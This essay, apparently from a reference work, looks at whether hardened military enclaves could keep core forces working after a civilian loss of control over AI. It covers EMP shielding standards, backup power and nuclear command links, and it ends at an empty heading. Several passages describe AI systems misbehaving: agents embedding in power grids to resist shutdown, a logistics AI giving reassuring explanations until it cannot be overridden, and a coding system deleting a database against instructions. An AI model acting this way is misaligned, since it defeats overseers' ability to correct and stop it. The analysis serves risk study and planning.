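# Hardened, self-sufficient military systems and the loss of civilian infrastructure

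## What these systems are for and what is claimed about civilian failure

Armed forces buy most of their electricity, telephone capacity and freight from the same companies that serve everyone else. They also keep a smaller set of systems meant to work after those companies have stopped, such as shielded command posts, generators with their own fuel tanks, government-owned cargo ships and computer networks with no link to the internet. The idea dates largely from the Cold War, when planners had to assume that a nuclear attack would destroy civilian supply within hours. More recently, these systems have become part of the debate about artificial intelligence. Some writers expect people to lose control of AI in the civilian economy, and in one version of that worry, the armed forces then fail because they cannot function without that economy. Whether they would fail depends a good deal on these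 systems, which were mostly designed for nuclear war.

A system is *hardened* if engineers have built and tested it to keep working through a stated physical effect, such as the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere. It is *self-sufficient* if it can run for a stated time on stocks, equipment and people already under military control. A system can easily have one property without the other. For example, a shielded bunker with two days of fuel is hardened but barely self-sufficient. An *enclave* is a set of military sites, vehicles and networks that is hardened, self-sufficient or separated from civilian systems, and its *endurance* is how long it can do its job after outside supply stops. *Core military capability* means the tasks a state most needs its forces to perform after civilian collapse, namely nuclear retaliation, defence of territory, and the movement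 and supply of forces.

Most of the public evidence on all this is American. Other countries face similar problems but publish less about them.

### Why armed forces lean on civilian supply

In the two world wars, the American grid mattered to the military mainly because it powered factories. *Powering the Fight* (Emanuel, Rogers and Rickerson, 2026) recounts that combat overseas ran on fuel, and bases at home needed electricity for little more than searchlights, signalling and, later, code work. Today, crews at domestic bases support drone missions abroad, run cyber operations and process intelligence as it arrives, so a blackout at home can leave soldiers overseas without cover.

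US military installations rely "almost exclusively" on the civilian grid, according to Santos (2026), in *The Hidden Security Challenge*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center. The best-known figure comes from CNAS (2009), a Washington think tank, which reported that 99% of the energy used at US installations came from off base and that companies owned 85% of the energy infrastructure the Defense Department relied on. Of the 63 bases that replied to a survey for *Climate Resilience*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, 62 relied on nearby communities for electricity, access roads or bridges, and telecommunications.

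Habit is part of the explanation. GAO noted in 2009 that the department had traditionally assumed that the commercial grid was very reliable and that outages would be rare, short and mostly due to weather. The department therefore bought diesel generators with short-term fuel supplies. For transport, the reason is more likely scale, since a merchant fleet big enough to supply a major war would sit idle between wars. The United States instead arranges access to commercial ships in advance.

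In *Statement of General Randall Reed* (2026), the head of US Transportation Command told the Senate that over 85% of American combat power is in the continental United States. Nearly any large war abroad would therefore require moving forces overseas first. He also said that commercial ships under the main sealift agreement supply nearly 20% of the dry-cargo capacity for getting forces overseas and over 95% of the seaborne dry-cargo capacity for sustaining them there. Government-owned ships also need civilian merchant crews. A separate agreement covers 18 commercial fuel tankers and reduces the military's reliance on foreign-flagged ones. *Military Mobility Depends on Secure Critical Infrastructure*, by Fixler, Montgomery and Lane, says that civilian railways, ports and airports would carry most of the troops and equipment in a rapid mobilisation.

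Communications are more mixed. The Pentagon's main long-distance network combines lines it owns with lines it leases, and DISA's *The Defense Information Systems Network* also lists commercial satellite services in its portfolio. Since 2022 the department has bought cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a shared contract. It is hard to judge from outside how much military work would stop if those companies' ordinary data centres went offline, since some of the capacity they sell to the military is separate from what they sell to other customers.

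The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts infrastructure weaknesses, cyber threats and supply bottlenecks among the obstacles European forces face in moving and supplying troops.

Some missions never fitted this arrangement. Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat to retaliate after an attack, and a large nuclear attack would very likely knock out power and telephones across the country it hit. A retaliatory force that stopped working when the local utility failed would therefore not deter an attack. During the Cold War, missile sites, nuclear facilities and radar stations became the forefront of American defence, and Emanuel and colleagues date the Pentagon's practice of placing backup generators on bases to the same period. Planners gave special protection to the links that carry orders to nuclear forces. Forces that had to cross an ocean still depended on railways,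 ports and merchant crews.

### The claim that civilian failure comes first

Set out as a chain, the claim runs:

1. AI spreads first, and with the least oversight, through the civilian economy.
2. People lose control of it there.
3. The armed forces depend on that economy for power, communications, fuel and transport.
4. The armed forces therefore fail as well, some time afterwards.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes the economic half of this as an "erosion of control". In their account, companies start by giving AI their emails and paperwork. Once AI-run operations set the pace, rivals need more AI to keep up, and people hand over more critical decisions, each time for a sensible reason such as saving time or money. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse.

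*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who put an irrecoverable loss of control, through economic competition or psychological manipulation, one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty years away. If he were right about both, people would live for years with little control, though they would presumably still have armies.

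Each link in a chain like this needs its own evidence, a point that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes against arguments about AI catastrophe in general. Here, military dependence on civilian infrastructure is well documented, but loss of control across a civilian economy is a forecast. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, examined the military's dependence in *Department of Defense Dependencies on Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The Washington Times (2025) reported the board's finding that attacks on infrastructure would "doom" a short conflict and, in a longer one, drain the public's will to fight.

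Whether civilian systems would fail first is also open to dispute. Hendrycks and his co-authors list militaries alongside companies among those that might become too dependent on automation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects states to build advanced AI into military systems within a few years, because a state that held back would be at the mercy of one that did not. If he is right, armed forces could lose control through their own use of AI, at the same time as everyone else or earlier, even if the civilian power supply had not failed.

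The objection from hardened enclaves challenges the final inference. Armed forces can depend heavily on civilian infrastructure without depending on it completely, and much of the American evidence concerns one demanding task, getting a large force across an ocean and keeping it supplied. An army that cannot do that may still be able to guard a border, and a missile submarine already at sea does not immediately need a railway. If enclaves kept the core military capabilities running and under human command while civilian systems were down, the armed forces would not have failed merely because the economy had. How much that would help depends on what "loss of control" and "civilian failure" mean.

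### What counts as loss of control

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems on which important outcomes depend. Official definitions differ mainly over whether people can get control back. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the two definitions that had the broadest consultation behind them and found that they conflict. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the risk is that humans lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report uses a narrower definition, under which systems must operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

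Stix and colleagues mention a real case in which a coding system wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This would count as loss of control under the EU wording but not under the report's, because the operators had no trouble regaining control. The 2026 edition of the report changed the condition again, requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases his whole scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

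Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" covers harm below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, though perhaps only with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control means events such as human extinction. The argument about surviving military systems concerns bounded loss of control, because a deviation is too small to require hardened enclaves and extinction would leave nobody to staff them. The argument also has to cover gradual disempowerment, in which people stay alive but slowly lose their influence. Stix and colleagues left this out of their scheme as too uncertain.

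*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whether or not they command the AI itself. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption alone may be enough. A months-long blackout that began with an AI fault could qualify even if every AI system involved was switched off. Under this definition, control also depends on who holds it and at what level, so a general staff could keep control while the economy around it had lost it, which is the situation the enclave objection describes. The EU wording concerns a model and the people directing it, and has no obvious way to express this situation.

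### Four different failures

"Civilian AI fails" can mean at least four things, and an enclave that copes with one of them may be useless against another:

- **(a)** Civilian AI services stop.
- **(b)** The grid and networks collapse for months.
- **(c)** Civilian AI systems act against their operators.
- **(d)** The same faulty AI model runs in civilian and military systems.

If AI services merely stop, power and fuel supplies continue. The stoppage harms organisations whose staff no longer know how to do the work without AI. Most enclaves should be barely affected, but a military unit suffers if its own software uses a commercial model, or if it buys from a supplier whose software does, such as a port that schedules its cranes with AI.

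Shielding and stocks matter most in a collapse of power and networks that lasts months, which is close to what Cold War planners had in mind. The cause could be a foreign attack, a storm, or the government's own decision. Gruetzemacher ranks responses to an AI system that is fighting its operators, and in the most extreme one the authorities shut down power and production to deprive it of what it runs on. He adds that a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse could create the same conditions. Because such a shutdown would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, he reserves it for imminent human disempowerment. So a state might deliberately collapse the grid to end a revolt of civilian AI, and its enclaves would then have to survive without the grid.

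Civilian AI systems that act against their operators may not cause a blackout. Hendrycks has suggested that the savvier AI agents would embed themselves in power grids and financial systems, which would make them harder to switch off. A base connected to such a grid would still have electricity, and its generators would help only if someone recognised the problem and disconnected the base in time, so separation matters more here than shielding. Engineers can simulate and test against an electromagnetic pulse, which is a fixed physical effect, but a capable hostile system can adapt and might try to reach the base through the contractor who services its generators.

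If military and civilian systems share a faulty AI model, the military systems could fail without the civilian economy failing first, or at all. Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when supposedly independent systems fail together because they have the same flaw. Sienicki and Sienicki think shared models are one way separate institutions could come to fail together. The Pentagon has already made agreements to run commercial AI models on classified networks.

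*Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives an invented example of such a fault. A defence ministry buys an autonomous logistics system from an outside vendor and deploys it after little testing. Over six months the system reroutes supplies based on its own threat assessments and gives explanations that satisfy its supervisors, until staff can hardly override it without disrupting operations. When a real supply disruption comes, the rerouting has left critical forward positions undersupplied. Fuel tanks and shielded walls would not protect against this kind of failure. Nothing like it is on record, however, so the example shows how the failure could happen but not how likely it is.

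### Four tests for an enclave

Four questions apply to any enclave: does it keep running, for how long, what can it still do, and who gives its orders?

A site that owns a generator may still stop running when the outside supply fails. Santos reports that American bases seldom check their backup supplies, and that missions often have backup generation that doesn't work, or none at all. Her brief rests on 26 interviews and a literature review, so it cannot give a failure rate, but it is a good reason to count as backup only equipment that someone has tested under load with the outside supply cut.

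Endurance needs to be measured in days, and the usual standards can mislead. US law requires the energy supply for critical missions to be available 99.9% of the time by the end of 2030, which allows just under nine hours of outage a year. A base with a reliable utility connection could meet that standard for a decade and still lose power two days after the utility failed. The Pentagon's separate policy of 14 days of backup power does set an endurance target, but its planners assume that two weeks is enough to outlast any grid disruption, which would not hold in a collapse lasting months. Endurance also depends on people, and Emanuel and colleagues point out that backup power on a base does not help the two-thirds of troops and civilian staff who live elsewhere and may have families without heat.

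A radar station that has electricity but no link to anyone who can act on its warnings contributes nothing to core military capability. Capability therefore has to be judged against a particular task, because a force may keep its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons long after it has lost the means to feed a division.

The last question is whether people with lawful authority still direct what the enclave does. They could lose that role if communications with them fail, if they die, or if officers come to approve whatever a machine recommends. Aschenbrenner expects the promise to keep a human "in the loop" to be abandoned, just as earlier assurances that nobody would connect AI to the internet were abandoned. This is the hardest of the four tests to check from outside, because states keep their command procedures secret. It is also the only one an enclave could fail with its power, fuel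 and communications intact.

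## Shielding against electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes above the atmosphere can disrupt electronics across an area the size of a continent, though its blast and heat do little on the ground. The disruption comes from a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of electric and magnetic fields that reaches everything within sight of the explosion. Outsiders can study hardening against HEMP fairly easily because the US Defense Department published an engineering standard for it in 1998, including pass criteria and test methods.

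### Three pulses from one burst

Engineers divide HEMP into three pulses, E1, E2 and E3, according to when they arrive. The figures below come from *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), guidance from CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian infrastructure, and from Horton's *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (2019), a presentation by the Electric Power Research Institute.

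| Pulse | Time after the burst | Peak field at the ground | Couples mainly into | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 1 nanosecond to 1 microsecond | 50,000 volts per metre | Circuits and the cables attached to them | Upset or burnt-out electronics |
| E2 | 1 microsecond to 1 second | 100 volts per metre | Antennas and outdoor cables | Similar to a nearby lightning strike |
| E3 | 1 second to about 5 minutes | Tens of volts per kilometre | Long power lines and undersea cables | Voltage collapse, overheated transformers |

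E1 begins when gamma rays from the bomb hit air molecules in the upper atmosphere and knock electrons loose. The Earth's magnetic field deflects these electrons, which makes them radiate. So many radiate at almost the same moment that their radiation adds up to one short, very strong pulse.

E3 instead comes from disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field, according to research for Oak Ridge National Laboratory that CISA quotes. The expanding fireball first pushes the field aside, which takes up to about ten seconds. Bomb debris then heats and ionises a patch of the upper atmosphere. As this patch rises through the field, currents flow in it and disturb the field at the surface below. E2 is the least worrying of the three because protection against E1 or lightning usually covers it.

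Length explains why power lines and small electronics fail differently. An E3 field of 35 volts per kilometre puts a harmless 0.035 volts across a one-metre cable but 7,000 volts across a 200-kilometre power line. E1 ends within a microsecond, in which light travels only 300 metres, so the voltage it induces soon stops rising much with length. But Graham and Pry (2017), in *North Korea Nuclear EMP Attack*, estimate that E1 could induce hundreds to thousands of volts in even a one-metre computer cable, and a few volts too many can destroy a microchip.

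E3 drives a slow, nearly direct current along a long line, and this current enters and leaves through the transformers' earth connections. Grid transformers are built for alternating current. As EPRI explains, the extra current saturates the transformer's core for part of each cycle, so the transformer overheats and draws reactive power, which the grid needs to hold up its voltage. If enough transformers do this at once, the voltage collapses. A solar storm in March 1989 had a similar effect on Quebec's grid, which went from normal operation to complete collapse in 92 seconds.

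The area that a burst can expose follows from geometry. If R is the Earth's radius and h the height of the burst, the horizon lies at a distance along the ground of

R·arccos(R/(R+h)).

With R at 6,371 km, a burst at 400 km exposes everything within about 2,200 km. Graham and Pry get the same answer with a shortcut, multiplying the square root of the height in kilometres by 110. At 30 km, the lowest height they count as HEMP, the radius is about 600 km. The pulse reaches everything within these distances but may not damage all of it, because the field varies greatly across the exposed area. The peak field is also uncertain. Los Alamos National Laboratory's nominal figure for a one-megaton burst at 200 km is about 25,000 volts per metre, half the value in the international standard.

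### How a protected building works

The usual reference for American sites is the Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998), better known as MIL-STD-188-125-1. It covers fixed command and communications sites, mainly those used for attack warning and nuclear retaliation, where even a momentary upset could abort the mission. A companion part covers transportable equipment, and command aircraft need separate hardening. The standard grew out of 25 years of military research and was the first of its kind, according to Baker's *Progress in the Development of HEMP Protection Standards for C3I Facilities*.

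Builders start with a continuous metal enclosure, normally of steel or copper, around all the critical equipment that can work inside it. They have to close every seam in the walls, ceiling and floor, and inspectors should check the seams during construction. The equipment inside needs no special hardening, so a site can in principle use ordinary commercial computers.

Engineers measure the result as *shielding effectiveness*, in decibels (dB):

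shielding effectiveness = 20·log10(field outside / field inside).

Shielding of 80 dB reduces a field by a factor of 10,000, so 50,000 volts per metre outside becomes 5 volts per metre inside. The standard sets a minimum for the whole enclosure that varies with frequency, and it specifies 80 dB at 1 gigahertz for the fittings that carry pipes, air and optical fibres through the wall. CISA also gives 80 dB or more as the level for missions such as nuclear command, but only 30 dB for civilian sites that can tolerate a few minutes of outage. A 30 dB shield would reduce the same outside field to about 1,600 volts per metre.

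A stronger weapon would make little difference inside a well-shielded enclosure. Graham and Pry report that two Russian generals described a warhead designed to produce more than 100,000 volts per metre. An 80 dB enclosure would cut that field to about 10 volts per metre.

The people inside still need air, water, power and messages, and every opening for these is a possible leak. Staff enter through two shielded doors with an interlock that keeps at least one shut except in an emergency evacuation. Ideally the doors stand at either end of a metal corridor at least five times as long as the diagonal of its cross-section. The corridor acts as a *waveguide below cutoff*, a metal tube that blocks radio waves too long to fit through it. For a square tube of width a, the lowest frequency that gets through is c/2a, where c is the speed of light. A corridor 2.4 metres wide therefore blocks only frequencies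 below about 60 megahertz, and the doors have to stop the rest.

Pipes and air vents need no doors because they can be made narrow enough to block the relevant frequencies. The standard requires a cutoff frequency of at least 1.5 gigahertz, which means a square channel can be at most 10 centimetres wide. Larger vents use a honeycomb of such channels.

Copper cables are harder to deal with because they can carry a surge through the wall. Each wire of a commercial power line passes through a filter and surge arrester. To test these, engineers inject a pulse of 2,500 amperes that rises within 20 billionths of a second, and no more than 10 amperes may appear inside. The filter and arrester must then survive two slower pulses undamaged, one of 250 amperes for a few milliseconds and one of 1,000 amperes for more than 20 seconds. The last 16 metres of the line must run underground. As a design goal,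 a switch should also disconnect the site from the grid when a pulse arrives.

Most telephone and data lines change from copper to optical fibre outside the building. The fibre does not conduct electricity, so it cannot carry the pulse's current inside, and it enters through a narrow metal tube. Where a copper data line has to remain, the pulse current reaching the inside is limited to 0.1 amperes.

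Antennas and some cooling equipment cannot work inside a metal box, so they need separate protection. The site must also have hardened generators so that it can run without commercial power. The standard does not cover the long-distance circuits between sites, although the Department of Defense notes that the mission depends on them and that losing a single site may bring down a network.

### Testing and upkeep

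Once the building is finished, testers divide the enclosure into squares about three metres across. They transmit from one side of each square and measure on the other, repeating the test at frequencies from 10 kilohertz to 1 gigahertz. They also check each door, pipe and cable entry. Builders repair any leak, and the testers measure again.

Engineers test the site a second time once the equipment is installed and running. The standard method is to expose the building to weak, continuous radio waves, measure the currents inside and scale them up to the strength of a real attack. Engineers also inject strong pulses into the cables. For antennas and other exposed equipment, they multiply the expected currents by ten to allow for uncertainty. None of these required tests exposes the whole working site to a full-strength pulse, so engineers must partly extrapolate to conclude that it would survive.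 The results also depend on the judgment of the site's own operational authority, which decides whether an upset during testing would have aborted the mission.

A shield can also deteriorate unnoticed. If a seam corrodes, a door seal wears out or a contractor drills a hole for a new cable, the computers inside keep working normally until a pulse arrives. The standard therefore requires built-in leak monitoring, labels on critical parts, training for all staff, new tests wherever someone has breached the shield, and retesting of the site at least every seven years. The Pentagon revised the standard in 2021 and restricted its distribution, so the 1998 figures may no longer be current. The summary in GlobalSpec's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities* (2021) confirms that periodic retesting is still compulsory, so a site that passed its tests when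 it opened but missed them for the next twenty years should not count as hardened.

According to CISA guidance, even this level of protection should add only 1% to 5% to the cost of a new system if designers plan for it from the start. This estimate may be a little optimistic, since one of the guidance's two principal authors led the programme that wrote the military standards and the other runs a company that works on electromagnetic protection. Retrofitting an old building is presumably much more expensive.

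Most systems do not get this treatment. Defense One (2022) reported that federal guidance allows civilian operators whose work is less urgent to rely on restarts and spare parts. Most of the armed forces may not be much better off. After a series of war games, Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio (2019) concluded in *Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2.0* that most US forces were ill prepared to fight with their electronics and radio links degraded. Their conclusion is an opinion, not an audit finding, and it covers jamming and other threats besides HEMP. It is consistent, though, with Graham and Pry's recollection that the Pentagon's Cold War effort went into protecting national command and the strategic forces.

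### Evidence from 1962 and from laboratories

Only a handful of nuclear tests have shown what HEMP does to equipment in ordinary use. In July 1962, the United States' Starfish Prime test exploded a weapon of about 1.4 megatons some 400 km above the Pacific. In Hawaii, according to Graham and Pry, 36 strings of street lights went out, a microwave relay station failed, long-distance radio links burnt out and burglar alarms went off. Hawaii did not suffer a long blackout, which Graham and Pry attribute to weak fields at that distance, the surrounding ocean and the sturdier vacuum-tube electronics of the time.

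The Soviet Union ran its own high-altitude tests over Kazakhstan in 1961 and 1962. Graham and Pry state that one of them destroyed the Kazakh electric grid. If true, this would be the most important evidence on the subject, because Kazakhstan had long overland lines and Hawaii did not. However, their source is a report by the Electric Infrastructure Security Council, a group that promotes grid protection, and a claim this strong needs better support than a second-hand account. The 1963 test ban ended such experiments, and later evidence comes from simulators and models.

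Simulator results depend heavily on what engineers test and how. Graham and Pry report that some critical, unprotected electronics have failed or malfunctioned in fields far below 1,000 volts per metre. If they are right, a 30 dB shield may not protect the most sensitive equipment, while the 5 volts per metre inside an 80 dB enclosure leaves a wide margin.

Horton describes a more detailed set of tests on protective relays, the digital devices that disconnect faulty power lines. EPRI's engineers exposed equipment directly to an E1-like field in one laboratory and injected surges into its wiring in another. The equipment withstood the field better than expected, but it failed at lower injected voltages than expected, and in the engineers' models, cables picked up higher voltages than expected. The main danger to the relays therefore came through the cables. The engineers also measured the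 shielding of existing substation buildings and found that a metal building closed on all six sides protected relays adequately. Both results support the military design, which relies as much on filters where cables enter as on the shielding wall.

### How much of the grid would fail

How long a hardened site would have to manage alone depends on what happens to the civilian grid, and the EMP Commission and EPRI (2019) disagree sharply about this. Congress set up the commission in 2001 and again in 2015, and the Defense Department funded it with money from Congress. William Graham chaired it, and Peter Pry was its chief of staff. EPRI's three-year study had the support of 63 US utilities.

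Graham and Pry call HEMP an existential threat. They repeat a warning that an attack could shut down the grid indefinitely and kill up to 90% of Americans within a year. The evidence for this figure is weak. Asked about it at a 2008 hearing, Graham replied that the country could probably support around 30 million people, a tenth of its population, as a rural economy. He was estimating how many people could live without modern infrastructure, so his answer is little evidence of how much infrastructure an attack would destroy. Graham and Pry also cite an estimate that an event like the Soviet test would damage about 365 large transformers and leave 40% of the population without power for four to ten years.

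EPRI modelled single bursts over 11 notional targets in the United States and found that a burst could cause a regional voltage collapse but was unlikely to damage large transformers on a wide scale. An earlier study, EPRI (2017), had also found only a limited number of transformers at risk from overheating. As Power Magazine reported, EPRI concluded that its research did not support the idea of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years. Horton expects recovery to resemble that from past blackouts, provided that utilities have hardened their equipment against E1.

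*Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019), by the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force convened at the US Air Force's Air University, commended EPRI's study but warned that policymakers who relied on it would not achieve effective protection.

Part of the disagreement is over how strong an E3 field to assume. EPRI's final analysis used 35 volts per kilometre, a figure supplied by Los Alamos. The CISA guidelines, which follow the EMP Commission here, recommend planning for 85. The current in a line rises roughly in proportion to the field, so the Commission's assumption means about 2.4 times as much current in each transformer. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton said that EPRI had looked only at the transmission system and did not want people to conclude that it had solved the problem. EPRI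 had yet to study power stations, and an attacker might use more than one weapon.

Both sides had something at stake, since utilities would have to pay for much of the hardening, and Graham and Pry were writing less than two weeks after the Pentagon stopped funding their commission. EPRI documented its case better, specifying the test levels and the attack. Regional collapse therefore seems a reasonable planning assumption. A national blackout of many months seems less likely, though nobody can rule it out while the effect on power stations is unknown. The Pentagon's 14-day target for backup power would probably cover a regional collapse if recovery went as it has in the past.

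### What passes through the shield

A shield blocks fields and currents but has to let wanted signals through. A filter on a copper line must pass whatever the line normally carries, and an optical fibre carries data straight into the building. A false order or a faulty software update arrives by the same routes, and 80 dB of steel shielding does not block it. The standard also allows ordinary computers inside the enclosure, which may have the same software faults as those outside.

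The metal enclosure itself helps only if the collapse of civilian power and networks begins with an electromagnetic pulse. If a storm or cyberattack caused the collapse, the generators and fuel inside would still be useful, but the enclosure's walls would add nothing.

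## How orders reach nuclear forces after an attack

A shielded command post is of little use if its crew cannot send orders to the missiles, bombers and submarines. *Nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3) consists of the people, equipment and procedures that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American NC3 has 250 ground, space and airborne systems. Different parts of the armed forces added these piecemeal over several decades.

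The system must always deliver an authorised order and never allow a weapon to be used without one. Planners call these conflicting requirements *positive* and *negative control*. Whether NC3 would survive an attack mostly concerns positive control.

### The everyday network and the thin line

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, divides nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into two layers. The first is an everyday network for running the forces in peacetime and in a crisis. Its main hubs are the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and, in Nebraska, the operations centre of Strategic Command, the headquarters for nuclear forces. An attacker knows where both are and would probably aim at them first.

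The second layer is the *thin line*, the small part of NC3 that must keep the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and certain commanders in touch with one another during and after a nuclear attack. *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (Guerrero 2019), a primer from the think tank CSIS, lists four kinds of link in the thin line: a wired network, short-range radio, hardened satellites and very low frequency radio.

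The two layers share some equipment, such as the hardened satellites, which also carry messages for ordinary military units. The thin line is therefore better understood as the minimum that must survive an attack than as a second network kept in reserve.

### From warning to order

If an enemy launches long-range missiles at the United States, satellites with infrared sensors detect the hot exhaust within minutes. Large radars in North America, Greenland and Britain pick up the missiles in flight 10 to 20 minutes after launch, according to Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*. The United States requires both because they rely on different physics, so a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

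Staff combine the two reports with intelligence and check with the sensor sites that the equipment is working. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, then judges whether an attack on North America is under way. That assessment goes to the president, the defense secretary and the chairman over an emergency conference line.

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If the radars confirm the attack after 10 to 20 minutes, a president who wants to launch the land-based missiles before they are destroyed has 10 to 20 minutes left for the conference, the decision and the order. The president can also wait, because submarines at sea would survive the strike. Harvey thinks the hardest case was always a cruise missile fired at Washington from a submarine close to the coast, which might give no warning. He writes that planners never adequately solved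 this problem.

The conference can run from the White House, the Pentagon, Nebraska or an aircraft. The president's decision then goes to what Harvey calls a "first tier", which could be the defense secretary or the commander of Strategic Command, but also the colonel on duty at the Pentagon or a senior officer aboard a command aircraft. The order then goes out to the forces as a short, authenticated *emergency action message*.

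The messages are short by design. Cold War planners wanted a president to be able to choose quickly among prepared options, which takes very little bandwidth. Harvey argues that a president facing a limited nuclear strike today would want far more bandwidth, for uses such as video calls with allies and perhaps with the enemy, and that the old system cannot supply it. The system may therefore protect a president's ability to give an order better than the ability to think it through first.

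### Four routes to the forces

Guerrero's four links fail in different ways:

| Link | Effect of nuclear explosions | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Wired network | A pulse or direct hit may disable its junctions | Fixed sites that an enemy can target |
| Ultra high frequency (UHF) radio | Blackout during the attack, good service afterwards | Reaches only as far as the horizon |
| Extremely high frequency (EHF) satellites | Blackouts of a few minutes | Low data rate under stress |
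| Very low and low frequency (VLF/LF) radio | None observed on signals that follow the ground | Very slow, and one-way |

The wired network uses copper near individual sites and optical fibre where many lines meet. Burying a line protects it from weather and all but fairly close explosions, though an electromagnetic pulse can still get in through the copper. Guerrero calls the network's chances of survival "highly questionable", because an attacker could cut off many sites by destroying a few junctions.

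Radio does not need junctions on the ground, but nuclear explosions free electrons in the air that absorb energy from passing radio waves. The loss in decibels is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, so a satellite signal at 30 gigahertz loses about a ten-thousandth as many decibels as a UHF signal at 300 megahertz on the same path. This is a major reason the military put its most important satellite links in the EHF band.

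The Space Force operates the current satellites, the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) constellation. They can send narrow beams that are hard to detect or jam. Their planned data rate is 19,200 bits per second in normal conditions and 75 under stress. At eight bits per character, a 300-character message would take an eighth of a second at the higher rate and 32 seconds at the lower one. The lower rate is fast enough for an order but too slow for an ordinary telephone call.

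VLF radio avoids the disturbed air in a different way, since its waves can follow the surface of the Earth. During past nuclear tests, Guerrero notes, such ground waves were unaffected. VLF also penetrates seawater, which blocks most radio. The distance over which a signal in seawater falls to 37% of its strength is

δ = 1/√(πfμσ),

where f is the frequency, μ the magnetic permeability of the water and σ its electrical conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre. At 20 kilohertz this distance is 1.8 metres. At 300 megahertz it is about 1.5 centimetres. A VLF signal ten metres down still has only 0.4% of its strength at the surface, so a submerged submarine needs its antenna fairly near the top.

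VLF signals are hard to transmit because their waves are so long. At 20 kilohertz one wavelength is 15 kilometres, and an efficient antenna has to be a sizeable fraction of that, so the Navy's relay aircraft trail a wire five miles (about eight kilometres) long, roughly half a wavelength.

Russia and China have similar arrangements. Guerrero reports that both countries use military satellites for both nuclear and conventional forces, and have low-frequency transmitters on land to reach their submarines.

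### How the forces receive an order

Minuteman III missile crews wait in underground control centres, which can receive orders by cable, satellite and very-low-frequency radio. If an attack destroys those centres, a crew aboard an E-6B aircraft can launch the missiles by radio, provided that the aircraft is within range and the silos are intact.

Bomber crews can get their orders on the ground or in flight. Two-way links matter more to them than to other nuclear forces because a president can recall a bomber before it reaches its target, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

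Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy, but also the slowest to communicate with. A VLF broadcast can carry orders to a submarine, but the crew cannot reply on the same link, so commanders may not know whether an order arrived. Guerrero cites a Navy admiral's claim that long-term contact with Trident missile submarines exceeded 99.99%, and that none on alert had ever missed an exercise launch order. This is good evidence that the radios and procedures work, but it comes from peacetime, when the transmitters were not under attack.

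According to Harvey, the general aim is for the president to have two survivable links to each force, of physically different kinds and two-way where possible. For a submarine, these could be VLF radio and a satellite link. Satellite signals cannot reach far underwater, so the crew would have to raise an antenna to use that link.

### The command aircraft

Two kinds of aircraft take over if the command centres on the ground are destroyed. The E-4B, a modified Boeing 747 from the 1970s, serves as a flying headquarters for the president and the defense secretary. The E-6B, a modified Boeing 707, relays orders to submarines and other forces, and can also launch land-based missiles and stand in for Strategic Command's operations centre. The Navy calls the relay mission TACAMO, short for "Take Charge and Move Out".

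Accounts differ on whether an E-4B is always in the air. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, state that at least one of the four is always flying. But the Pentagon handbook they cite, which is the better source here, describes only an aircraft "continuously ready to launch within minutes" from varying bases.

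An aircraft on the ground needs enough warning to take off before it is hit. A few minutes would be enough in an attack by long-range missiles, and varying the base makes the aircraft harder to find. Harvey worries about a surprise attack from a nearby submarine, which might not give the crew those minutes. He also mentions a senior officer "flying airborne alert" on an E-6B, so at least one command aircraft may sometimes be in the air already.

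An airborne command post that survives the first hour still depends on the ground for fuel, rested crews and spare parts, and Boeing closed the 707 production line in 1991. The aircraft can stand in for a command centre until someone restores it or sets up a new one. It is much less suited to a civilian collapse that lasts for months, unless its bases have enough fuel and staff to keep it flying.

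### Where the thin line touches commercial infrastructure

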